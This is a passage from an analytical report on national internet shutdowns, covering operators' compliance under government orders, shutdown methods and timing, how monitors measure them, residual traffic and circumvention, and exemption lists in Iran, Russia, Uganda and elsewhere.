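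Telenor needed the authorities' approval to sell its business and leave, which gave them another hold over the company. While it waited, they stopped some of its employees, including a Norwegian citizen, from leaving the country. Telenor completed the sale on March 25, 2022. Its call records, which show who contacted whom, when and from which mast, stayed with the business. Telenor said it could not make its employees in Myanmar break the law by deleting data. The company avoided running the interception system, but its refusal to do so probably did little to help its former customers. Citizen Lab's *The Architecture of Digital Repression* (2026) describes Myanmar's telecoms sector as dominated by the military.

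### Delay and apparent defiance

Irancell, Iran's second-largest mobile operator, is the clearest recent example of delay. On January 8, 2026, the authorities ordered it to join a nationwide communications shutdown. Bloomberg's unnamed sources say its chief executive, Alireza Rafiei, took about two hours to block phone calls. Irancell's majority shareholders are backed by the state and have ties to the security forces. They replaced Rafiei with a military veteran without telling MTN, the South African company that owns the other 49 percent.

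The two-hour delay may have been due to resistance, caution or ordinary technical problems. Iran's Fars news agency treated it as disobedience, according to CTV News' *CEO of Iranian telecom operator fired for failing to block internet*, while a note from the shareholders said only that Rafiei had moved to another role. Whatever the reason, other executives now know how little delay the authorities will tolerate. MTN can't easily follow Telenor's example and leave. It has been trying to sell its stake since 2020, but US sanctions and limits on moving money have prevented a sale.

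A provider that stays online during a shutdown may have the government's permission. The Egyptian provider Noor kept working for several days after the others went down, until it went offline on January 31. This looks much more like an exemption than a refusal, because Ramadan reports that Noor carried stock exchange traffic and that the government had moved some economic operations onto its network. Raouf, however, cites Noor as evidence that the other providers could have refused too.

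### How many companies have to agree

A government can get two companies to comply more easily than fifty. In 2012 Renesys, a company that monitored internet routing, used this idea to rank countries by how many domestic providers had a direct connection to a foreign provider. Its explanation, reposted in Gizmodo's *Could an Internet Blackout Happen in Your Country*, compares that count to the number of phone calls, legal writs or attacks needed to cut the country off. Quartz lists the ranking's four risk bands, and Gizmodo Australia gives the size of the safest group.

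| Providers at the border | Renesys's assessment | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Severe risk of disconnection | 61, including Syria, Libya, Ethiopia and Myanmar |
| Fewer than 10 | Significant risk | |
| More than 10 but fewer than about 40 | Fairly low risk | |
| More than 40 | Extremely resistant | About 32, including the United States, Canada and Australia |

Compliance is also easier to check when there are few providers. An official who has phoned two gateways can quickly see whether either is still carrying traffic. If there are forty, the official has to find and pressure each one, and any of them can wait to see what the others do. Renesys thought a government facing that many providers could still do serious damage by closing the largest, but considered a rapid nationwide shutdown implausible.

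In Egypt, Vodafone contacted its two rivals, learned that they had the same order, and then complied. Marsden raises the possibility that Egypt's small market could have helped the companies resist, because three operators can agree on a joint refusal more easily than forty can. But contacting its rivals may have made it easier for Vodafone to comply, since it no longer had to worry about being the only network to shut down.

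The ranking covers only a country's links to the rest of the world, so it is of little use for judging the local mobile cuts that are common in India. It also counts companies regardless of who owns them, and a state that controls several providers may need only one phone call to shut them all down. State ownership is also common among operators of international links. According to UC San Diego's *A quarter of world’s Internet users rely on infrastructure at high risk of attack*, researchers in 2022 were surprised by how many submarine cable operators were state-owned. CAIDA, a research group that studies the internet's structure, notes that the Renesys census considered only one scenario, in which a government forces local operators to close their international links.

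The number of providers can change quickly. The UC San Diego researchers found that Bangladesh went from two to more than 30 after the government opened the market to private companies, while Cuba and Sierra Leone still relied almost entirely on one. But more competition doesn't guarantee that a network will stay up, because soldiers can visit several companies in one night. Telenor entered Myanmar in 2014, after Renesys had put the country in its highest-risk group, and the army still shut down the networks in 2021. The number of providers is probably a better guide to how long a shutdown takes to organise than to whether a determined government can impose one.

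### Refusals that nobody sees

We can't estimate how often operators refuse from these cases or from the global counts, which leave out orders that never took effect. The counts also miss partial successes, where an operator gets an order narrowed. If a company persuades a ministry to cut off one district instead of five, only a one-district shutdown is counted. Vodafone says it tries to challenge demands that are too broad, but its successes would be largely invisible in the counts.

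Companies' own disclosures do not fill the gap. In 2015 Vodafone decided not to publish figures on orders to block or restrict services, partly because there was no consistent way to count them. A two-week block on a social network could count as one order, 14 daily updates, about 400 hourly updates or 4 million affected users. Vodafone had also considered legal limits on disclosure and the risk to its staff. Telenor's list covers only two of the roughly 60 weeks between the coup and the sale. In February 2011 Human Rights First, an American advocacy group, wrote to Egypt's operators. Vodafone, Noor and LINKdotNet replied but Etisalat and Telecom Egypt did not, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Egypt* (2011), so much of what is known about the Egyptian companies comes from those that were willing to talk.

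The bias runs in more than one direction. Operators have good reason to keep a successful refusal quiet while the government is in power, and to exaggerate their resistance once it has fallen. Governments may want to publicise a punishment to warn other companies. Irancell's two-hour delay became public only after its chief executive lost his job.

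## How is a country taken offline, and how long does it take?

Once engineers start, they can take most of a country off the internet in about 20 minutes. The whole operation can still take a day or more, because someone has to decide on the shutdown, the order has to reach every company that must act on it, and someone has to check that the networks went down. How much of this outsiders can see depends largely on the method.

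### Four ways to cut the connection

The simplest method is to withdraw a provider's BGP routes, which leaves the rest of the internet with no path to that provider's addresses. Data may still get out. Data Center Dynamics explains that during Syria's exam shutdowns, requests could leave the country but replies had no path back. A withdrawal is easy to detect because it works only if the change reaches routers everywhere.

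A government can instead leave the routes up and discard the traffic. This requires a gateway that most foreign traffic has to cross. In Iran, the state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC) runs the main one. Its engineers can set the routers to drop packets without sending an error message. The country still looks connected on a routing map, but almost nothing there responds.

For a government, the big advantage of filtering is that it allows exceptions. Doug Madory, an analyst at the network-monitoring company Kentik, makes this point in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026). If Iran had withdrawn its main routes, the whole country would have become unreachable, including the users and services on the government's exemption list.

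Mobile data can be cut separately. A mobile company can refuse data connections in its central systems, switch off particular masts, or withdraw the routes for its mobile customers. Iran's three large mobile operators seem to have withdrawn their routes in November 2019, according to *Iran's nation-wide Internet blackout* (2019), a study by OONI, a project that measures internet censorship. A cut to a few masts may not show up in national figures. In the days before January 8, 2026, people in Iran reported many local cuts, but none was big enough to register in Kentik's national statistics.

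The crudest method is to cut fibre or power. Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues (2013) point out in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* that this usually requires people at the equipment, which may be spread over a wide area. When a link goes dead, the routers beside it withdraw the routes that depended on it, so from abroad a cut cable can look the same as an engineer's command to withdraw those routes.

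Power failures are just as hard to tell from shutdowns. In *Natural disasters and government interference*, Ohlsen (2026) compares a power cut in Tanzania in June 2026 with the government's blackout there eight months earlier and finds the data nearly identical. But a power failure can cut less traffic than an order to operators. Belson (2026) reports in *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* that internet traffic fell by about 65 percent when Cuba's entire grid failed on March 16, 2026. Batteries and generators presumably kept some of the network running. Uganda's order to mobile operators two months earlier cut traffic effectively to zero.

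### What outside observers can see

IODA, a monitoring project at Georgia Tech, describes its three signals in *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026). It checks public routing data every five minutes. It pings about 4.2 million blocks of 256 addresses at least once every ten minutes to see which respond. It also uses a "telescope", a range of unused addresses that collects stray traffic, much of it from infected computers. If this traffic stops coming from a country, the country has probably gone offline. None of these signals covers a domestic network like Iran's. Someone inside the country would have to measure that, at considerable personal risk.

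Cloudflare Radar uses traffic data from Cloudflare, a company that delivers many websites and runs a public service for looking up web addresses. It is a good indicator of whether people are using the internet, but it counts only traffic that reaches Cloudflare, and the cause of a fall in traffic cannot be determined from the traffic data alone.

NetBlocks, an independent monitor, scans a country's addresses and publishes connectivity as a percentage of normal levels. It tracked Iran's 2019 shutdown this way almost in real time, but did not explain how it weighs large networks against small ones (NetBlocks, 2019). RIPE NCC, which hands out internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, runs collectors that record BGP announcements. These records can show very precisely when a route was withdrawn, but they can miss a gateway filter.

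Relying on one data source can lead to serious mistakes, because a shutdown may not show up in it. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that 80 to 88 percent of the country's address blocks stayed in the global routing tables throughout its 2022 and 2026 shutdowns. The study's routing data for 2022 came from 3:30 am Iranian time, outside the hours of that year's nightly mobile curfews, so the curfews do not appear in it.

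Scans can also suggest a recovery that hasn't happened. During Iran's blackout in spring 2026, the number of Iranian devices the scanning company Censys counted rose sevenfold in six weeks. After service returned, it climbed to 3.6 times its level before the shutdowns. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka probed some of these addresses and got identical replies, even from addresses that cannot belong to a device. They concluded that equipment at Iran's gateway was generating the replies. Anyone relying on the device count would have thought the blackout was ending weeks before it did.

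### Where the time goes

The time a shutdown takes has four parts. Decision runs from the event that prompts the shutdown to a final order. Transmission is the time it takes for the order to reach the people who can carry it out. Execution runs from the first command to the loss of service, and verification lasts until someone confirms that the networks are down.

| Shutdown | Decision | Transmission | Execution | Verification |
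|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January 27, 2011 | Ministers agreed a week earlier | Officials phoned operators; exact time unclear | About 85 percent of address blocks gone in 20 minutes | Route collectors logged the losses to the second |
| Iran, November 15–16, 2019 | Unknown; followed a fuel price rise | Regulator's notice to providers; time unknown | About 21 hours to reach 7 percent of normal | NetBlocks confirmed it that evening; some networks lasted for days |
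| Afghanistan, September 29, 2025 | Provincial cuts began two weeks earlier | Ministry and regulator told operators; time unknown | Two-thirds of address blocks gone in 20 minutes | Routes and ping responses fell together |
| Iran, January 8, 2026 | Unknown; protests began in late December | Unknown | 2 hours 15 minutes to almost no traffic | Clear in traffic data, barely visible in the main routes |
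| Iran, February 28, 2026 | Within hours of the first airstrikes | Unknown | Most traffic gone at 07:06 UTC, more at 11:47 | Clear in traffic data, barely visible in the main routes |

Only execution shows up reliably in network measurements. Decisions become known through court papers, leaks or a spokesman's post, and we rarely learn when an order reached an engineer. The verification column is also a substitute for the time when the government itself was satisfied that the shutdown had worked. Published shutdown times therefore mostly measure execution and leave out delays that could matter a lot in an emergency.

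### Egypt: 20 minutes after years of preparation

On the evening of January 27, 2011, route collectors could see 2,928 Egyptian address blocks. The first lasting losses came at 20:24 GMT (22:24 in Cairo) and grew to 236 blocks over the next two hours. About 2,500 more blocks disappeared within 20 minutes, starting at 22:12:26 GMT. By 23:30, only 176 blocks (6 percent) were left.

Dainotti and colleagues conclude that the key decisions were closely synchronised, although they warn that the order in which providers went offline does not show who acted first. The shutdown was easier because all of Egypt's submarine cables connected through one exchange controlled by the state telecoms company. The authorities had also been practising parts of the shutdown since 2008, so the 20 minutes cover only the last step of a long process.

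### Iran: from most of a day to about two hours

Iran's 2019 shutdown was much slower. The government raised fuel prices at midnight on November 15, and NetBlocks detected the first outages in the city of Mashhad that evening. Connectivity fell sharply across several networks at 21:15 UTC, or 00:45 on November 16 in Iran. According to OONI, the three big mobile operators lost connectivity at about 14:00 UTC on November 16. Some customers lost service sooner. A screenshot published by ARTICLE 19 (2020), a free-expression group, shows a phone on the largest network with no connection at 11:30 UTC.

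The fixed-line providers followed over the next five hours. Shatel went down at about 17:00 UTC and ParsOnline an hour later, while Iran Telecom's routes fell in three steps. At 18:45 UTC national connectivity was 7 percent of normal. It was still falling slowly 65 hours later, when NetBlocks reported that some of the last networks were going offline.

According to OONI, each company carried out the order separately, some by withdrawing routes and others by blocking traffic. Sources disagree about when the routes were withdrawn. OONI shows a third of Iran's announced address space disappearing on November 16, whereas Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka find hardly any change until after November 17, when the share of blocks announced fell from 85 percent to 55 percent by November 21. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka seem to count a block as announced if any part of it is, which would hide many early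 losses.

By 2026 the authorities were blocking traffic at TIC's gateway. At 11:42 UTC on January 8, TIC began withdrawing its routes for IPv6, the newer of the internet's two address systems. Few people would have noticed, since most Iranian traffic uses the older system, IPv4. The main cut started at 16:30 UTC, or 8 pm in Iran. *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (Belson, 2026) reports that traffic fell by nearly 90 percent in half an hour and was effectively zero by about 18:45 UTC. IODA's data still showed 98 percent of IPv4 address space in the routing tables.

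The second cut came on February 28, after American and Israeli airstrikes began. Kentik's data in *Internet and Airstrikes* (Madory, 2026) show that most traffic disappeared at 07:06 UTC and some of the rest at 11:47. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka date this shutdown to March 1, when their daily scans first show the full collapse. The traffic data are better evidence of when the shutdown began.

### Afghanistan: two weeks of provincial cuts, then the whole country

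The Taliban began Afghanistan's internet shutdown in the provinces. On September 15, 2025, a spokesman in Balkh province announced that the Taliban's leader had ordered an end to fibre internet there to "prevent vice", according to *Out of reach* (2025), a report by the UN mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA). As many as 15 provinces then lost service. The Internet Society (2025) reports that telecoms companies negotiated with the government without success.

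Afghanistan's telecoms ministry and regulator ordered the national shutdown, and companies warned their customers before it took effect (Afghanistan International's *Afghanistan Plunged Into Blackout After Nationwide Telecom, Internet Shutdown*, 2025). On September 29, fixed lines failed for almost half an hour from 11:30 UTC, which may have been a test or a false start. The full cut began just after 12:30 UTC, or 5 pm local time.

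*Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions* (Belson, 2025) reports that Afghanistan's announced IPv4 space fell from 604 blocks of 256 addresses to 197 in 20 minutes, and kept falling for another 90 minutes. Eight blocks remained at the end of the day. Kabul lost its traffic about half an hour after the other regions, probably because the mobile company Afghan Wireless went down more gradually than the rest.

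### Why some shutdowns take minutes and others a day

Equipment does not explain why some shutdowns were slow. In 2019 Iran's three mobile operators lost their routes at roughly the same time, so a single company could evidently act fast. Most of the 21 hours the shutdown took passed between one group of networks going down and the next. Some of this delay was probably government policy, since the cuts began in particular cities and spread as the protests grew. The rest came from many companies carrying out the order separately.

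A central gateway removes much of the need for that coordination. In January 2026, traffic on Iran's state, commercial and mobile networks collapsed by similar proportions even though different companies ran them. The shutdown took longer than Egypt's 20 minutes, but the comparison is loose because the Egyptian figure is based on routes and the Iranian one on traffic. Filtering may also take longer to set up if officials want to keep some users online.

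Rushing a shutdown can also disable services the government meant to keep running. IODA cites a report by Project Ainita, an internet-freedom group, that the January cut seemed rushed because, along with foreign traffic, it took down Iran's domestic network and the SIM cards of approved users. These were supposed to make a shutdown bearable, and both had kept working during the June 2025 shutdown.

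A shutdown can look almost instantaneous when its hour is set in advance, because the measured time leaves out any work engineers did beforehand. Uganda's regulator told mobile operators to suspend public internet access at 18:00 on January 13, 2026, and traffic collapsed on schedule, but the engineers could prepare before then. Similarly, if a data-centre operator knew in advance that an AI halt required cutting the power at 18:00, a punctual cut would probably be little evidence of how fast the operator could respond to a surprise order.

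### Exam shutdowns as rehearsal

If practice makes shutdowns faster, the effect should be clearest in Iraq and Syria, which have repeatedly cut the internet for school exams. Iraq's cuts have become shorter. In May 2016 they lasted three hours, from 5 to 8 am, according to The Verge Today's *Iraq shuts down internet to prevent students from cheating on exams*. A later ministry notice set the length at two hours. In May 2026 the ministry planned cuts of an hour and a half, from 6:00 to 7:30 (Internet Society, 2026), and Ohlsen found that the June cuts lasted about that long. The Internet Society lists a 50-minute window for August, but the same entry gives the length as an hour and a half, so the 50-minute figure may be a mistake.

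Syria withdraws its internet routes for each exam and announces them again afterwards. Access Now counted 11 such disruptions in six weeks. Sudan has a similar routine. In April 2026 it imposed ten cuts in 11 days, each from about 11:45 to 15:15 UTC.

These cases are decent evidence that a practised shutdown can start and stop on time, since a government would be unlikely to plan a 90-minute cut if it expected the network to take hours to come back. There is only weak evidence here that practice makes shutdowns faster. Iraq published its timetable on May 19 in both 2025 and 2026, so operators had warning, and the shorter windows may simply be a response to complaints about the disruption. A timetable may matter more than repetition, because Uganda also kept to its scheduled hour even though its previous election shutdown had been five years earlier.

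Practice also helps less when the task changes. In June 2025, Iran blocked traffic nationwide without withdrawing routes, but it still knocked out its own domestic network the following January. Libya seems to have learned while carrying out its shutdowns in February 2011. On the second night of its internet curfew, the state provider withdrew its routes and restored them about an hour later, but the country stayed offline until morning. Dainotti and colleagues think engineers set up packet filters while the routes were down. Libya then used filtering for its next shutdown, which lasted nearly four days.

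### How service comes back

Internet access can be restored as quickly as it is cut. Egypt's providers began announcing their routes again at 09:29:31 GMT on February 2, 2011, after about five and a half days offline. By 09:56, more than 2,500 address blocks were back. The Republic of Congo went offline for about 60 hours around its election in March 2026, after which traffic quickly returned to its earlier level. Afghanistan's national shutdown lasted 48 hours, according to CADE's *UN report examines effects of nationwide connectivity loss in Afghanistan*.

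Governments that want to keep control bring service back in stages. In Iran in November 2019, restoring service took much longer than cutting it off. ARTICLE 19 has published a text message that an Iranian provider received on November 20, with instructions for the first phase. Companies, universities, government offices, police and news agencies could reconnect, unless they were in areas of unrest such as Shiraz or Khuzestan province. National connectivity was only 8 percent on November 21 and 22 percent on November 23. All providers were back by November 27, but the provinces of Khuzestan and Sistan and Baluchestan waited a couple of weeks longer.

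Traffic returned in a less orderly way in January 2026. A little came back on January 21 and vanished about a day later. It returned briefly again on January 25, then more lastingly from January 27. Madory describes many services as still unreliable after that, with sporadic blockages. On February 15 a routing error briefly disconnected part of the country, and less than two weeks later the second shutdown began.

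That shutdown lasted 88 days, according to *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026), a report by the Iranian digital-rights project Filterwatch. Kentik called it the longest national shutdown since Libya's nearly six-month blackout in 2011. It ended on May 26, and the monitors' measurements again differed. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka probed Iran from five cities abroad and found an abrupt change in the results from all five within the same 18 hours, which suggests one central action. Access returned gradually for users. Cloudflare (2026) measured traffic at no more than 40 percent of the year's peak that day, with 91.6 percent of web requests coming from Tehran. Traffic later reached 90 percent of its pre-shutdown level, then settled at about 59 percent. Both accounts can be right, because a government can open the gateway in one step and still limit who gets through it.

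Some parts of a network may not come back at all. In late May, Iran was still announcing almost none of the IPv6 addresses it had withdrawn on January 8.

Reconnection can also release malicious traffic that the shutdown had blocked. Within two hours of the first Egyptian routes returning on February 2, 2011, attackers were flooding the Interior Ministry's website with traffic. Stray traffic from Egypt also rose well above its pre-shutdown level. While the country was offline, a botnet, a group of infected computers under remote control, had begun scanning the internet worldwide for machines running a particular service. The infected computers in Egypt had lost contact with their controller, but they were still running and still infected, so they joined the scan when the routes came back.

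## How much traffic still gets through?

Very little traffic gets through a full blackout, but a block on a single platform can leave most of its users connected. During Iran's two blackouts in 2026, most traffic measurements were between a fraction of 1 percent and 4 percent of normal. In Russia, Telegram had about 79 percent as many monthly users in June 2026 as in January, even though the authorities had blocked it almost completely in between.

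The authority permits some of the remaining traffic by exempting banks, ministries or favoured people from the shutdown. The rest comes from people circumventing it. Traffic figures usually combine the two, so a low total does not show who is still connected.

### Measuring what remains

Researchers can calculate residual connectivity by dividing the traffic during a shutdown by the traffic normally expected. Figures from the end of Iran's spring blackout allow a rough calculation. According to Cloudflare's *Iran Internet partially restored* (2026), traffic on May 26, the day service began to return, was roughly 15 times the level of the week before and peaked at 40 percent of the year's maximum. Dividing 40 by 15 gives traffic just before the restoration as about 2.7 percent of the year's maximum.

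This estimate is approximate, partly because it compares the blackout with the year's busiest moment rather than an ordinary day. But it fits other reports. In mid-April, bne IntelliNews' *Iran's international internet traffic remains near zero despite slight uptick* (2026) also cited Cloudflare data, showing traffic rising from around 1 percent of normal to 2 or 3 percent.

Different organizations' estimates of how much traffic gets through a shutdown can differ by a factor of 40 or more. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) gives three estimates for the start of the spring blackout. Cloudflare's data showed less than 0.1 percent of the previous maximum, the cybersecurity company Whisper estimated about 1 percent, and NetBlocks reported about 4 percent.

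Older shutdowns are harder to compare because observers often counted routes instead of traffic. CircleID's *Internet in Egypt Offline* (2011) found 239 Egyptian networks still reachable on January 28, 2011, slightly more than Dainotti and colleagues had counted late the previous night.

| Shutdown | What observers measured | Share remaining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January 28, 2011 | Routes | About 9% | CircleID |
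| Iran, June 2025 | International traffic | About 10% | Aceto and colleagues |
| Iran, January 2026 | Traffic reaching Cloudflare | A fraction of 1% | Belson |
| Iran, January 2026 | Responses to pings | About 3% | Aceto and colleagues |
| Iran, March 18, 2026 | Devices answering scans | About 0.4% | Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka |

These figures can be too high because they include networks that the shutdown never filtered. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that some apparent survivors of the Iranian blackouts, including the content-delivery company ArvanCloud, used foreign connections that never passed through the state's gateway. The figures can also be too low, because the usual monitors don't detect satellite traffic.

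The share of traffic that still gets through can also differ from the share of people who stay connected, because one exempt company may move as much data as thousands of households. In June 2025, Iran's international traffic fell by about 90 percent, yet Aceto and colleagues report that millions of Iranians kept some access to the global internet.

### Platform blocks leave many users connected

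Russia provides the best figures for a platform block because Mediascope, an audience-measurement company, still counts the users of blocked apps. The authorities began restricting Telegram in August 2025. By early April 2026, only 5 percent of the service was available to people without a VPN, according to OSW's *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026). (A VPN, or virtual private network, sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, often in another country, so the local network cannot see its final destination.)

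Monthly figures suggest that Russia's block on Telegram achieved little. Nearly 96 million people there logged into the app in January 2026, according to calculations cited in Meduza's *Telegram founder says 65 million Russians use app daily via VPN* (2026). In June it still had 75.7 million monthly users, and WhatsApp, which was also almost completely blocked, had 63.5 million (Meduza's *Kommersant* (2026)).

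The block looks much more effective in the daily figures than in the monthly ones. www1.ru's *Russians spend less time online* (2026) reports that Telegram's daily reach fell by 49.3 percent between January and May, to 40.2 million, and WhatsApp's by 43 percent, to 25.6 million. Over the same period the state-backed messenger Max grew by 36.6 percent. The daily figures are probably the better guide to how far the block changed people's habits, because a person who got through to Telegram only once in June still counts as a monthly user.

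Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, said in April that 65 million Russians were using the app daily through VPNs. That is well above Mediascope's figure for May. Both could be accurate if the audience was falling quickly, but Durov had an obvious reason to portray the block as a failure.

A poll provides some independent evidence that many people got through. The Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, found in March 2026 that 49 percent of respondents still read Telegram channels at least once a week (Meduza, *49% of Russians still read Telegram channels despite blocking, Levada poll finds*, 2026).

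### Why VPN downloads do not give a circumvention rate

News reports on shutdowns often say that demand for VPNs has risen many times over. This shows that many people want to get round the block, but not how many succeed. Russians downloaded 14 times as many VPN apps in March 2026 as a year earlier, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. CEPA also cites an estimate, modelled from search volumes, that up to 66 million Russians, or more than 45 percent of the population, used VPNs in April.

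If the number of users had also grown 14-fold, only about 3 percent of Russians would have used a VPN the year before, which the surveys rule out. In March 2025 the Levada Center found that 84 percent of older respondents did not use circumvention services, so roughly 16 percent did, even though older people are among the least likely to use them. The circumvention rate depends on how many people have a working connection. Downloads can diverge widely from that number because they count new installations, including those that replace VPNs the authorities have blocked.

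Download counts are also a poor measure of VPN use because many people install several VPNs as backups (The Moscow Times, 2026). Russia's communications regulator has no reliable count of users either. Alexei Kozlyuk of the VPN Guild, an industry association, told the newspaper that if the regulator could track every VPN connection, it could block them all.

A proper circumvention rate would be the share of a service's former users who still reach it by a route the authority has not permitted. Researchers could estimate this by asking a representative sample, during the block, whether they had used the service before, whether they had reached it in the past week, and how. Levada's polls come fairly close. Researchers could also measure traffic on the devices of a consenting panel before and after the block. Mediascope's figures are close to this, but they do not separate people who used a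 VPN from the few who got through without one. Some former users will also have switched to Max by choice, so not everyone who stopped using the service had tried and failed to reach it.

Surveys and panels are much harder to run during a blackout, because phone lines may be down and people may not admit to a stranger that they own illegal equipment. No such survey appears to exist for Iran's 2026 blackouts, so nobody has a good estimate of the circumvention rate.

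### Why ordinary VPNs fail in a blackout

*The price of access* (Payande, 2026) cites a Tehran Chamber of Commerce report that about 82 percent of Iran's internet users rely on VPNs. VPNs help under ordinary censorship, which blocks only foreign traffic that matches a list of banned sites or methods. During a blackout with an exemption list, the gateway discards everything the state has not approved, so a VPN's foreign server becomes unreachable too.

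Aceto and colleagues conclude that no circumvention tool that depended on ordinary connections could work during the January 2026 shutdown. By January 27, the state was letting more traffic through and more VPNs worked, but total traffic was still about 25 percent of its earlier level.

Some unauthorised access returned during the spring blackout. Payande interviewed ten business owners, technicians and users in Iran, and found that from the second week people were selling custom connection profiles by word of mouth. A gigabyte cost 4 million to 7 million rials, 40 to 70 times the pre-war price of about 100,000. Ten interviews are too few to show how many people bought this access, but the price suggests that supply fell far short of demand.

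Other Iranians used apps that pass messages directly between nearby phones by Bluetooth. One of these, Noghteha, had more than 72,000 downloads between January 8 and 10. That is equivalent to less than 0.1 percent of the population, and download counts do not measure how many messages arrived. The app had no independent security audit, so protesters could not be sure their messages were private.

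### Satellite terminals in Iran

Satellite internet was the main route out of Iran that did not depend on the state's gateway. Aceto and colleagues cite an estimate that civil rights groups had helped smuggle in about 50,000 Starlink terminals since the 2022 protests. Prakash (2026), in *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation*, puts the number of people cut off at 92 million, or 1,840 people per terminal. If ten people had shared each terminal, satellite access would have reached about 0.5 percent of the population. The real share could be lower, since some terminals were probably broken, hidden or switched off.

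Even so, such a small share can matter a great deal for getting information out. Michigan Public's *There's an internet blackout in Iran* (2026) describes satellite links as one way videos and images of the crackdown reached the outside world. A few thousand connections barely restore ordinary life, but a government that wants to hide killings may need to block nearly all of them.

Iran's government tried to block Starlink in several ways, including jamming its signal. An expert quoted in Desmarais's *Iran could be blocking Starlink during internet blackout* (2026) said the jamming may have used mobile equipment like that used by Russia in Ukraine. The often-reported figure that up to 80 percent of data packets were lost comes from one digital-rights expert, Amir Rashidi, who based it on anonymous reports from users, according to Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks*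 (2026). Aceto and colleagues say that the disruption varied by place and time, and that some connections were not affected.

Police also targeted people who sold and used terminals. *Iran's Crackdown on Starlink Sellers Hits Rare Link to Internet* (Prinsloo and Newman, 2026) reports 46 arrests and 139 seized devices. The seized devices are about 0.3 percent of the estimated total, so on these numbers the raids directly removed few terminals. Fear of punishment may have done more to reduce their use. Under a law passed this year, owning or using a terminal can carry the death penalty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran passes 1000 hours offline* (2026). Terminals that sell for about $550 in neighbouring countries cost as much as $2,000 in Iran, according to Payande.

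Uganda's government could cut off satellite internet much more easily because Starlink cooperated. The company switched off its service there on January 1, 2026, after the regulator asked it to, according to the Internet Society's *Internet access suspended during elections* (2026). In Iran, by contrast, Starlink reportedly gave users free access during the January blackout. So satellite internet also has a control point, the company that runs the satellites.

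### Who stays online with permission

The crudest exemption is to leave one provider running. In Egypt in 2011, that provider was Noor, which served the stock exchange and several banks, according to Converge Digest's *Renesys* (2011). This is quick because nobody has to write a list of exemptions, but it keeps all of the provider's customers online, including any the government wants offline.

Uganda's regulator used a list of functions for its election shutdown in January 2026. Its order, published in full in New Vision's *Uganda Communications Commission explains internet shutdown* (2026), exempted:

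- national referral hospitals
- core banking systems, cash machines and tax payments
- immigration, voter verification and the counting of results
- electricity, water and fuel distribution
- air traffic control and railway signalling
- the tools that operators use to run and repair their networks

These exemptions applied only to non-mobile connections. Operators had to tell the regulator which systems they had exempted, log all the traffic and report any suspected breach within 30 minutes. An operator that could not separate exempt users from everyone else had to shut down its entire internet service, which gives operators a reason to work out the separation in advance. A similar rule might be useful for data centres, where an owner may not be able to stop one customer's computation without stopping everyone else's.

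A list of allowed websites is hard to get right. Kashmir's authorities published one with 153 entries on January 18, 2020 and expanded it to 301 six days later. Lakshané and Waghre tested the longer list for *Analysis of URLs Whitelisted in Jammu and Kashmir* (2020), using a browser tool that blocked everything else. Only 126 entries were usable to any degree, and 68 of those had lost important features. Users could reach the login pages of only two of 15 banking websites.

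The officials had listed only the main addresses of these services, but a modern web page needs material from many others. Banks also often put their login pages on a separate address. Lakshané and Waghre ran their test on a fast connection, so people in Kashmir, who had only 2G, probably found even fewer of the sites usable.

### Russia's list for mobile shutdowns

Russia's exemption list applies to mobile internet cuts, which the authorities often order to disrupt Ukrainian drones. The first version, described in Reuters' *Russia lists local apps that will survive its internet blackouts* (2025), included government services, online marketplaces, the Mir payment system and Max, but not WhatsApp.

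By July 2026, mobile internet restrictions had become normal in much of Russia. Aris (2026), in *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent*, cites an analysis of about a billion mobile sessions by Vigo, a network-monitoring developer. Only 30.5 percent of sessions in the Central Federal District, which includes Moscow, ran without restrictions. In the border regions of Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod, about 12 percent did. Even whitelisted services were sometimes unavailable. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, was on the list but would not load on any of the four big mobile networks in late July.

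The purpose of the cuts is disputed. Re: Russia (2025), an analysis project, argues that security cannot explain their scale. In its view, the Kremlin turned to lists of permitted services because blocking individual platforms had failed to move people to Russian ones. The very low figures near the border are evidence that drones are at least part of the reason. But drones do not explain why Max is on the list and its foreign rivals are not, so the government probably has both motives.

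### Iran's tiers of access

Iran's system goes furthest, because it grants exemptions to particular people. Most of the population can reach only the domestic network. Officials, state media figures and other government allies have "white SIM cards" with unfiltered access to the global internet. Approved businesses and professionals can buy an intermediate level of access, called Internet Pro, from mobile operators.

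According to Filterwatch's *From the Open Internet to Internet Sovereignty* (2026), applicants for Internet Pro must show a business licence or similar document, and the operator checks that the applicant's national ID matches the owner of the SIM card. The customer then accepts responsibility for how the connection is used and receives access tied to a specific, often permanent, internet address, so that the state can trace everything they do. The access is still selective. Three customers of the operator MCI said that WhatsApp worked for them from April 4, but Telegram did not.

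The number of people with these privileges is unknown, according to Modern Ghana's *Inside Iran's new two-tier internet access, as blackout drags on* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reports that students could not get Internet Pro, and neither could women who had supported their families by working online.

### Why governments make exceptions

The most basic reason some traffic still gets through is that the state needs the network too. Uganda's government could not easily have run its election without the systems that verify voters and count results. Keeping banks and payment systems online is almost as important, because a failure there quickly affects people uninvolved in the protest or the war. At the end of May 2026, Vladimir Putin ordered officials to keep health services, the government services portal and electronic payments available during Russia's internet cuts, according to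 The Moscow Times' *Putin Orders FSB and Government to Make Critical Services Available* (2026).

Exemptions can also reward loyalty and spread propaganda. *Iran's Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026) quotes an Iranian government spokesperson who said in March that access was going to those who could "carry the voice of the government further". These exemptions are hard to reconcile with the official explanation that the blackout protected the country from cyberattacks. Javadi Yeganeh, a sociologist at Tehran University, pointed out that military officials and diplomats kept full access even though they were more likely targets.

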